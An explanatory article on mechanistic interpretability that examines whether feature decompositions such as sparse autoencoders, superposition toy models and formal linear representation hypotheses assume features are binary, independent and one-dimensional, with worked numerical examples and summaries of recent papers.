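# Are neural network features binary, independent and one-dimensional? The assumptions behind interpretability decompositions and how they are tested

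## What is a feature direction, and what are the three assumptions?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes an activation vector for every token, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Anyone with access to the network can record this vector, but the individual numbers are hard to interpret. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one neuron, meaning one number in the list, often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

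Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations, have therefore looked for a better unit than the neuron. Their most common candidate is a direction. On this view, each concept has its own direction, and the activation vector is a sum of vectors along these directions. The length of each vector shows how strongly its concept applies. This description seems to rest on three assumptions: that concepts are either present or absent, that they vary independently, and that each needs only one dimension. Twentieth-century structural linguists, who broke speech sounds down into small sets of two-valued features, argued over the same three points.

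### Directions, probes and steering

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, the current word being plural, or the passage being about a bridge. A direction is a vector of length one in the space of all possible activation vectors. If a network stores a feature along a direction, the activation vector extends further in that direction when the feature is present or stronger. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if its features correspond to directions. It adds that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, a network may need many layers to compute whether a remark is sarcastic and still store the result along a single direction.

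The idea goes back to word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", which suggests a direction for gender. How often this kind of arithmetic works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and less than 30% in a larger one.

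Researchers mostly use probes and steering to connect a direction with a feature in a modern network. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, w·x + b, with weights fitted on labelled examples. If the sum predicts the label on new examples, a linear read-out can recover the feature from that layer. The result depends heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. Nanda and colleagues probed a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Lee, Canby and colleagues report that probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. Researchers could easily have mistaken the lower accuracy for evidence of a nonlinear code.

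To steer a network, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector while the network runs and observes how the output changes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its activation, the model's answers shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

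Probing and steering support different claims, which Lee, Canby and colleagues think the literature often conflates. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether later layers use it. Steering gives evidence about whether the network uses a direction, but doesn't show that the direction is the only way the network represents the feature. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. A single direction can push a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but the network may still represent refusal in other ways, in other layers, that nobody has identified.

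Probes and steering deal with one feature at a time. A decomposition claims more, because it accounts for the entire activation vector:

x ≈ z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zM·aM

Here x is the activation vector, with n entries. The directions a1 to aM form the dictionary and are the same for every input. The numbers z1 to zM change with the input and give the amount of each direction in x. Even if a probe for each feature predicts it correctly, the contributions can fail to add up to x, because directions that overlap may include the same part of the vector several times.

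### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

We don't know the directions in advance, and there may well be more of them than the vector has entries. If so, the equation has infinitely many solutions for any given x, and we need a further condition to choose one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, assume that each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown directions, so nearly all the z's are zero on any one input.

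The sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns this supposition into a training procedure. It is a small network with one hidden layer, and researchers train it on activation vectors that they have recorded from the large one. Each unit of the hidden layer is a latent. The encoder computes the activation of latent i:

zi = ReLU(ei·x + bi)

The vector ei and the number bi come out of training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents and a constant vector c:

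x̂ = c + z1·a1 + … + zM·aM

Training adjusts e, b, a and c so as to make this quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z1 + … + zM)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Without another rule, training could lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking every z and lengthening every a to match. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

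Another version replaces the penalty with the top-k rule, under which the encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This directly fixes L0, the number of active latents on an input or its average over many inputs. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, point out that no principle determines what k should be. In their runs on one layer of a language model, the normalised reconstruction error fell from 0.065 with 32 active latents to 0.026 with 256.

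An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a tiny language model has read "The night ferry to Oslo was late", and that its activation vector on the last word is x = (3.1, 1.4, 0.3, 0.5). An SAE with six latents has learned the following dictionary (c is zero):

| Latent, as a researcher might label it | Direction | Encoder result before ReLU | Activation z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. delay | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
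| 2. sea travel | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3. Nordic countries | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4. legal terms | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5. cookery | (0.6, 0, 0, −0.8) | −0.7 | 0 |
| 6. French text | (0, −0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |

Three latents are active, so L0 is 3. The decoder adds 3.0 of "delay", 1.5 of "sea travel" and 0.5 of "Nordic countries" to get (3.0, 1.5, 0.3, 0.4). The squared error is 0.03. The activations sum to 5, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.05 and the total loss is 0.08. A top-k rule with k = 2 would set "Nordic countries" to zero, and the squared error would rise to 0.36.

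The same reconstruction also equals 3.3·a1 + 1.5·a2 + 0.3·a4 − 0.5·a5, which would describe a sentence about delay, sea travel and the law, with a negative coefficient for cookery. This reading is consistent with the four numbers in x, but the method rejects it because ReLU excludes negative coefficients and the penalty favours the smaller sum.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

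Much of the literature calls the latents themselves "features", which obscures the question of whether a latent corresponds to anything the network represents. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires on apostrophes and hardly anything else. When they removed its contribution, the prediction that dropped most was the letter "s", as expected. But the latent doesn't fire on all apostrophes, and two others cover different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't". We can't tell from the dictionary alone whether the network has one feature here or three.

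### What "binary" can mean

"Binary" may describe the concept that a feature represents. A concept is binary if it has only two values, such as singular and plural. Many concepts vary by degree instead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions weight, loudness and redness, and predicts that the size of the activation along the feature direction will track the degree of the property.

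"Binary" can also describe a latent, in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a latent is either silent (z = 0) or active (z > 0). Every SAE with a ReLU has this property by construction, so observing it proves nothing about the network. In the stronger sense, a latent always fires at one fixed strength when active, so the strength carries no information beyond whether the latent is active. Lee, Davies and colleagues treat this as a special case of their mathematics. If all activations are 0 or 1 and the directions are nearly at right angles, the squared length of the activation vector roughly equals the number of active latents. In the ferry example, the squared length of the reconstruction is 11.5, although only three latents are active. Most of that comes from the high activation of "delay".

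Binary concepts and all-or-nothing latents don't imply each other. A network could represent a two-valued concept at many strengths, depending on how clear the evidence in the text is. It could also represent temperature, a graded concept, with several all-or-nothing latents that switch on one after another as the temperature rises.

### What "independent" can mean

Suppose the features "ferry" and "harbour" each apply to one token in a hundred. If they were statistically independent, both would apply to one token in ten thousand. In real text they surely occur together much more often, so the presence of one makes the other more likely.

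They are still causally separable, which means that one can change while the other stays fixed, however often they occur together. A writer can mention a ferry in a sentence without mentioning a harbour. "Dog" and "mammal" fail this test, because no edit to a text can remove the mammal and keep the dog.

Orthogonality is a property of the dictionary. Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles under a stated inner product, which is the rule for measuring lengths and angles. In the table, "delay" and "sea travel" are orthogonal, while "Nordic countries" and "legal terms" overlap, with an inner product of 0.6. Orthogonality alone is weak evidence that two concepts are separable. Lee, Canby and colleagues cite work showing that even random concepts are almost orthogonal in a space with many dimensions.

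So finding orthogonal directions doesn't show that the features are statistically independent, and the network may be able to vary features separately even when they are strongly correlated.

### What "low-dimensional" can mean

On one reading, an individual feature is one-dimensional if its whole contribution to the activation vector is one number times one fixed direction. The standard example of a feature that breaks this rule is the days of the week, which researchers have found arranged in a circle, so each day's position needs two coordinates.

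On the other reading, a few axes are enough to describe the whole representation. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, finds the orthogonal axes along which data vary most. It suits such representations because the first few axes capture nearly all of the variation.

The superposition hypothesis keeps the assumption that each feature is one-dimensional, but holds that a network stores more features than its activation vector has entries. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Lee, Davies and colleagues distinguish superposition from the linear representation hypothesis, which requires features to combine by a fixed matrix, as in the decomposition above, but doesn't specify how many there are. In their formal statement, superposition requires more features than dimensions, however those features combine,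 so either hypothesis could be true without the other.

"Linear" is also ambiguous. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on how to state the linear representation hypothesis, and distinguishes a claim about one-dimensional directions from a claim about addition and scaling. Under the second claim, the representation of two features together is the sum of their separate representations, and doubling a feature's strength doubles the length of its vector. A feature that occupies a plane can obey both rules without being one-dimensional. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that "linear direction" can refer to several properties of increasing strength, one of which is that a representation splits into linearly independent features. The few directions active on one input can be linearly independent, but a whole dictionary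 can't be if it has more directions than dimensions.

### Some features, or all of them?

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), written in a personal capacity by Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, divides the linear representation hypothesis into a weak and a strong claim. The weak claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong claim is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak claim well supported but the strong one speculative, because finding many features that are directions doesn't show that the network uses nothing else.

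He also distinguished the strong claim from the assumption, often made alongside it, that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. This assumption could fail even if every feature is a direction. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. If a network stored such a counter along a direction, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably not work out what it meant. Certifying a network as safe by listing all its features and checking each one requires both the strong claim and this assumption.

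The strong claim rules out circular features, so the circular representation of the days of the week counts against it, and Lee, Davies and colleagues call the claim widely disproved. Lee, Canby and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute the weak claim, because it covers only "some" features and a defender can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of them. They prefer to test one feature at a time, in a specified model, layer and dataset, and ask whether a linear map predicts the feature to within a tolerance fixed beforehand. Their definition allows the feature to be binary, a single number or a vector, so their version of the hypothesis doesn't require concepts to be binary or one-dimensional. Smith's strong claim does require practically every feature to be one-dimensional, but it also leaves open whether features come in degrees and whether they are independent.

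### Where an assumption enters

An assumption can enter through a theory of the network, a method's training objective, or a researcher's reading of the result. When it is part of a theory, the theory's results depend on it. The SAE gives each latent one direction and forbids negative amounts. Its penalty adds up the latents separately, with no term for pairs that tend to occur together, which amounts to a prior belief about how features are distributed. When reading results, Templeton and colleagues illustrate a latent with texts from the twenty inputs that activate it most strongly. A short label based on such texts makes the latent look like a yes-or-no detector, even though its activations vary in strength. Cunningham and colleagues use automatic scoring that is less prone to this, because a language model predicts how strongly the latent fires on other samples of text and the score correlates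 those predictions with the real activations.

The consequences of a false assumption depend on how a paper uses it. If the linear representation hypothesis fails for some feature, a theorem that presupposes it no longer applies to that feature. The findings of a probe or an SAE still stand as observations, but the case for having chosen that tool is weaker. Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 149 the year before, and a large share of the work they classify invokes the hypothesis only to justify a linear method.

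A method can also score well on its training objective while misdescribing the network. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary may instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". It would reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with one active latent per input, where the true description has two, so it would do very well on both reconstruction and sparsity. Lee, Davies and colleagues note that, in the extreme, an unlimited dictionary can memorise one direction per input, which makes every activation vector trivially a sum of directions.

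Reconstruction error and L0 therefore can't distinguish six directions from nine, but an intervention could. We could take the vector that turns a red circle into a blue one and add it to the activation vector for a red triangle. If the network stores colour separately from shape, its output should now describe a blue triangle, which we would have no reason to expect if it stored nine unrelated combinations.

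## Does superposition need sparse and independent features?

A network that stores more features than its activation vector has entries must give some of them overlapping directions, and overlapping features distort each other's read-outs. The amount of distortion depends on how often these features are active at the same time. Sparse, independent features are the easiest to store this way because they are rarely active together. Features in real text are far from independent, however, so a theory of superposition must also account for dependent features.

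### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues used invented features because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network. Each input is a list of numbers z1, z2, …, zm, one for each feature. A feature's value is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the basic experiments, they drew each value independently, so no feature carried information about another.

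These features are sparse and statistically independent, but they aren't binary. An input with a feature at 0.2 differs from one with the same feature at 0.9, and the network has to preserve the difference. The exact distribution doesn't matter. *Toy Models of Superposition* says in a footnote that the choice of a uniform distribution is arbitrary and that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural.

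The network squeezes the list into an activation vector x with n entries, where n is smaller than m, and then reads each feature back out:

x = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + … + zm·am

ẑi = ReLU(ai·x + bi)

The model uses the same vector ai to write feature i into x and to read it out. Training adjusts these vectors and the biases bi to reduce the squared errors (zi − ẑi)², each weighted by the feature's importance. The design resembles an SAE in reverse, because the researchers know the features and study the narrow x in the middle.

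One experiment used 20 features and a vector of 5 entries to store them, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other fifteen. A version without the ReLU did the same at every level of sparsity, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, the network stored more features along overlapping directions as sparsity increased, beginning with the less important ones.

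A smaller model had five features and two hidden dimensions to store them in. When all the features were always active, it stored two of them. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

### Three features in a plane

A case small enough to check by hand shows why sparsity makes the difference. Take three vectors of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart: a1 = (1, 0), a2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and a3 = (−0.5, −0.87). The inner product of any two is −0.5. With all biases at zero, the read-outs are as follows:

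| Feature strengths | Activation vector x | Read-outs before ReLU | Read-outs after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the read-out is perfect. When two are active at full strength, each halves the other's read-out. If one of them is half as strong as the other, its read-out is zero. Three equally strong features cancel out, so x is the same as when no feature is active.

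How often these errors occur depends on sparsity. Suppose each feature is either off or at strength 1, and is on with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error of the triangle is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative, which gives two features perpendicular directions and always guesses the average value p for the third, has an error of p − p². The triangle is better whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.004 for the triangle and 0.048 for the alternative. At p = 0.5, they are 0.56 and 0.25, so dropping a feature is better.

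Elhage and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the full model by splitting its expected error according to how many features are active. As S approaches 1, nearly all of the error comes from inputs with at most one active feature. On those inputs, negative interference adds no error, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive interference. The pentagon requires this bias because its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.31.

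In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features shared dimensions in a few fixed ratios. For example, some formed opposite pairs, with two features in one dimension, and others formed triangles, with three features in two dimensions. The researchers suspected that such regular geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

### Features that occur together

Even when features are sparse, the triangle makes larger errors if they coincide. If features 1 and 2 always occur together, with each still active for only 5% of inputs, the average error rises to 0.031, about eight times the figure for independent features. If the three features are instead mutually exclusive, as "this text is in French", "in German" and "in Dutch" are for a text in a single language, the triangle makes no errors, even if one of the three is always active. Superposition of this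 kind needs features that seldom coincide. Sparse, independent features meet this condition, and so do mutually exclusive features, which are not independent and need not be sparse.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also reports how training arranges dependent features. In one series of experiments, the features in each set were always active together, with separately drawn strengths. With two pairs of features in two dimensions, training placed the partners in each pair at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other. Three pairs can't all be arranged this way in two dimensions, and the partners ended up side by side, so each raised the other's read-out when the other was active too. In another series, only one feature in a set could be active at a time, and training placed those features in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference.

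A larger model had two sets of ten correlated features but only ten hidden dimensions. Directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was mainly between directions from different sets. On inputs that involve only one set, the model behaves almost as if there were no superposition. If real networks are similar, principal component analysis might work on a narrow range of inputs even if it fails on the full range.

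When space is short, two linked features can also merge. The network then stores their sum along one direction and loses the difference between them. With six features in three linked pairs and two entries, the outcome depended on how often the features were active:

| Share of inputs on which a feature is active | Result |
| --- | --- |
| up to about 5% | six separate directions in a hexagon |
| about 5 to 15% | one pair merged |
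| about 15 to 20% | two pairs merged |
| about 25 to 50% | all three pairs merged |
| above about 50% | the solution of principal component analysis |

A network can therefore still represent correlated features in superposition if they are sparse enough. But correlation changes which features share dimensions, so a theory that treats the placement of directions as arbitrary suits only independent features.

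### How many features fit?

Training finds one arrangement of directions, which may not be the best possible. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study the limit mathematically by asking how many entries an activation vector needs to hold m features when at most k are active. The storage scheme must work for every combination of k features, however likely that combination is. The theorems therefore assume sparsity, through k, but make no assumption about independence.

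Garg and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that x is a sum of feature vectors, as in the toy model. Linear accessibility means that each feature i also has a probe vector wi, and that wi·x stays within a small error ε of the feature's true value zi. The literature often treats the claims as equivalent, and they cite the toy-model paper as an example. However, the two claims require very different numbers of dimensions.

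If x only has to represent the features linearly, and any method of decoding is allowed, about k·log(m/k) entries suffice. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. The decoder returns whichever list of feature values would produce x with the smallest sum of absolute values.

The triangle helps show why this works. When features 1 and 2 are both at strength 1, the linear read-outs wrongly give 0.5 for each. But if features can't be negative, the only lists that produce this x are (1, 1, 0) and those that add the same amount to all three strengths, such as (1.1, 1.1, 0.1). The correct list, (1, 1, 0), is the one with the smallest sum.

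If k of m features are active and must be read with linear probes, about k²·log m entries suffice, and at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. These formulas leave out constant factors. With the constants set to one, natural logarithms and a million features, ten active features need about 115 entries under unrestricted decoding, while about 1,400 suffice for linear probes. With twenty active features, the figures are about 220 and 5,500. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of entries needed under unrestricted decoding and quadruples the number that suffices for linear probes.

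Linear reading needs more dimensions because a probe is a fixed weighted sum, which can't adjust for which other features are active. Every other active feature j adds zj·(wi·aj) to the read-out of feature i, and in the worst case all these errors have the same sign. With k features active, each overlap must be smaller than about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Fitting m directions into a space with no overlap above μ takes roughly log(m)/μ² dimensions, and substituting ε/k for μ gives the k² factor. A nonlinear decoder estimates all the features jointly, so it can tolerate much larger overlaps.

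The proof of the lower bound applies to every choice of vectors. If x has too few entries, some probe must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates these k features pushes the error past ε.

The ReLU adds less capacity than the triangle might suggest. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for strictly binary features, where the probe has a bias and a ReLU and only needs to separate present from absent. So assuming that features are on or off allows little extra capacity here.

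The result confirms that, for a fixed number k of active features, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of entries in the activation vector. But it grows this fast only when k is small, and the paper mainly considers values of k around log m, or about 14 for a million features. If k is 300, roughly the number of latents active per token in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, the lower bound for a million features is about 130,000 entries, far more than the several thousand in a typical activation vector. This comparison is rough, because the true constants may differ and latents may not match features one to one, but it suggests that a language model doesn't provide a reliable linear read-out for every possible combination of features. It would only need one for the combinations that occur in text, and these depend on which features occur together.

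The theorems require a probe for "cat" to be nearly perpendicular to the direction of "happy", but they don't require the directions of "cat" and "happy" to be perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues construct a scheme in which all feature directions nearly coincide and linear probes still recover every feature, though it relies on long vectors. If all the feature and probe vectors have a length near one and the error is small, each probe lines up with its own feature, and different features are nearly perpendicular. The distinction between probes and feature directions matters for SAEs, where the encoder vector ei and the decoder direction ai of a latent often differ. The encoder vector reads the feature and the decoder direction writes it, so neither needs to be the "true" direction.

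### The order among the directions

Many arrangements of directions would be consistent with these capacity results, but the ones found in language models do not look arbitrary. The days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, and SAE directions for related concepts form clusters. Some interpretability researchers conclude that the superposition hypothesis is incomplete, even if it is true.

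Their argument starts from an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and an accurate label on every latent. If superposition fully explained the activation space, we could describe the space to a colleague by listing the features, saying when each is active, and adding that their directions are some nearly perpendicular set. She could build a space with the same features from this description, but she might put Monday next to Thursday, and any later layer that relied on the order of the days would stop working. We could send her the exact directions instead, but she would understand the order no better from a huge table of numbers than from the network's own weights.

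The toy model includes features that occur together. Training put these features at right angles whenever there was room, and side by side only when there wasn't. Minimising interference doesn't obviously explain why related features would form clusters, let alone a circle in the right order.

Sparse decompositions can be useful despite this objection. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) accepts that meaningful features sometimes have a more complicated geometry than single directions, but notes that sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, can still find local structure and higher-dimensional features.

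### When interference helps

Lucas Prieto and colleagues, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain part of this order by dropping the assumption that interference is always harmful. They kept the toy model's network but replaced its invented features with words from real text. Their main dataset was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other common function words. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word appears in the passage and 0 if it doesn't. This representation is called a "bag of words" because it ignores word order and repetition. They used about 1.6 million of these inputs for training and 180,000 for validation.

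These features are binary, whereas Elhage and colleagues used graded ones. They also have the correlations of real language, and the researchers know exactly what the features are, which isn't true of the features in a language model.

The read-out of "Christmas" is the sum of the word's own contribution and the interference from every other word in the passage. Interference from unrelated words is noise, but "December" often appears in the same passages as "Christmas", so its presence is evidence for "Christmas". If the two words' directions overlap, "December" raises the read-out when "Christmas" is likely to be present. A negative bias and the ReLU keep the output for "Christmas" at zero when only related words are present.

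To test this, Prieto and colleagues compared the read-out of a word on its own with its read-out in a real passage. If interference only did harm, the read-out would be most accurate for the word on its own. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, the network explained more than half of the variance on validation data, but almost none when it received the word alone. In 81% of the validation passages that contain "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the read-out. "Christmas" on its own gave 0.2, where the correct value is 1, and words such as "December" added much of the missing 0.8. The drawback is a weaker read-out when the word appears in an unusual context.

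Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights, favours storing only the main axes along which words vary together, as principal component analysis does. The squared lengths of the feature vectors then add up to the number of entries in x. Filtering out interference instead requires every feature vector to have a length near one, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. For 10,000 words and 200 entries, the total is 200 if only the main axes are stored and roughly 10,000 if interference is filtered out.

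The results fit this account. With 200 entries, the word vectors formed clusters for categories such as sports and proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 entries and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. In a separate test with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, networks with fewer than six entries reproduced the circle. Networks with six to ten entries arranged the features in opposite pairs, as in the toy model, and those with twelve gave each feature its own perpendicular direction.

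The months of the year show the same effect in real text. "January" appears in more passages with "February" and "December" than with "August", and principal component analysis of the raw word data already puts the months on a circle. The month vectors in the network with 1,000 entries also form a circle. A decoder without a ReLU recovered 98% of the months' variance, even though no two month vectors were perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because a linear read-out works despite the overlap between features.

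Linear superposition doesn't replace the older account. In a network with 800 entries, the researchers counted a word as recovered if the decoder explained at least half of its variance. By this standard, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder, so most of the words that the network stored well still relied on filtering. A word can also have a sensible position without being stored well. Even words with less than 30% of their variance explained fell into meaningful clusters, apparently because the network had placed them according to the words they appear with, without recording much about each one.

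The circles and clusters also appeared when the researchers used a different collection of web text, and when they trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, to report which words had occurred so far. All of these tasks reward a network for storing which words are present. A language model has to predict the next token, which may require a different arrangement.

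Correlation can't account for every ordered arrangement either. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a network that received pairs of large US cities and had to say in which compass direction one lay from the other. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities co-occurred more often than any other two. A linear probe nevertheless predicted the coordinates of cities it hadn't seen, explaining 98% of their variance. Keeping only the part of the representation that held the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part lowered it to 22%. The network arranged the cities as a map because it could solve the task by subtracting their coordinates.

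The paper calls such stored quantities value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features, which record whether something is there. To tell the two explanations apart, it suggests checking whether the features' arrangement matches how they occur together. This check may not settle much for the months in a language model. Months appear together in calendar order, which could explain a circular arrangement, but a model could also use a circle to calculate which month comes three months after November.

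## What do the formal linear representation hypotheses assume about concepts?

The toy model takes a list of features as given and is used to study how a network stores them. The formal versions of the linear representation hypothesis start with a definition of a concept, from which researchers try to prove that a language model represents each concept as a direction. A theory that defines concepts as two-valued can't be used to discover that some have more values, and a proof that assumes concepts are independent applies to real text only where they are.

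Most of these theories concern the last step of a language model, which is simple enough for exact mathematics. The model has an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary, and compares each one with the final activation vector x. The larger the inner product x·u, the more probable the token:

P(token) is proportional to exp(x·u)

For any two tokens, the odds therefore depend only on the difference between their output vectors:

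log [P("queen") / P("king")] = x·(u("queen") − u("king"))

This makes differences between output vectors natural candidates for concept directions.

### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For the male–female concept, these include "man" and "woman" as well as "king" and "queen". They consider only binary concepts, to keep the exposition simple. A concept has a linear representation if the vector differences for all its pairs point the same way, though their lengths may vary. The definition thus requires each concept to be one-dimensional, and experiments have to show which concepts meet this requirement.

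If the differences do share a direction w, the equation above makes w a probe for gender, because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man" are both multiples of x·w. A probe trained on text might partly detect French instead of gender if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men. Word pairs avoid this problem, so the definition works even if concepts are correlated in text.

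For steering, the theory uses pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". If the differences between their activation vectors share a direction v, adding v to an activation vector raises the odds of the female word. Park and colleagues prove that adding v also leaves the odds unchanged for every concept causally separable from gender.

Two concepts pass the formal test for causal separability if a word exists for every combination of their values. Gender and English–French pass, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian fail, because a word can't switch to French and to Russian at once.

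### Orthogonality by choice of inner product

Training doesn't determine the angles between concept directions, so we can't test whether concepts are separable by checking whether their directions are perpendicular. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation vector by the transpose of A's inverse, every product x·u stays the same, and so does every prediction. But the angles can change. If A keeps (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), two perpendicular directions end up 45 degrees apart.

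Park and colleagues therefore choose a causal inner product, defined as one under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Because orthogonality is part of the definition, the theory doesn't derive it from training. It remains an open question whether a single inner product can satisfy this condition for all separable pairs at once. If one exists, it also maps each concept's word direction w to its steering direction v, so researchers can build steering vectors from word pairs.

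In principle, we could find this inner product by first finding the directions of a great many concepts, but that would be impractical. Park and colleagues take a shortcut by assuming a form of independence. If we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, its position along one concept's direction should tell us nothing about its position along a separable one. For example, learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof needs only the weaker condition that the two positions are uncorrelated. It leads to this formula, where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors:

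⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

Using this formula is equivalent to whitening the space, or rescaling it so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension, and the researchers set all of these numbers to one without a principled reason. They also point out that the assumption concerns a list in which each token counts once. Separable concepts may well be correlated in running text.

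They tested the theory on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 language model, using 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from a standard collection of word analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how well that pair lined up with it. The pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

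Under the estimated inner product, most concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were mainly within two groups, the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

The directions also worked for probing and steering. The French–Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction didn't. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". A large enough shift in the male–female direction made "queen" the most likely and moved "king" out of the top five.

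The near-zero inner products are the weakest part of this evidence, because two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of only about 0.016. Lee, Canby and colleagues also cite a result by Golechha and colleagues that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability. The blocks are stronger evidence, because random vectors wouldn't produce them. The alignment of the word pairs and the success of steering don't depend on orthogonality.

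### Language generated from binary variables

Park and colleagues define linear representations but don't explain why training should produce them. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of language, in which m hidden concepts, each with the value 0 or 1, underlie every text. Each combination of values has its own token. A context fixes some of the values and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen". The language model has to learn the probabilities of the open values given the fixed ones.

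The first route to linear directions relies on independence. Suppose 30% of the people mentioned in texts are female, whether or not they are royal. In any context that leaves gender open, the odds of "queen" to "king" are then 3 to 7, and so are the odds of "woman" to "man". A model that has learned these odds satisfies, for every such context,

x·(u("queen") − u("king")) = x·(u("woman") − u("man")) = log(3/7) ≈ −0.85

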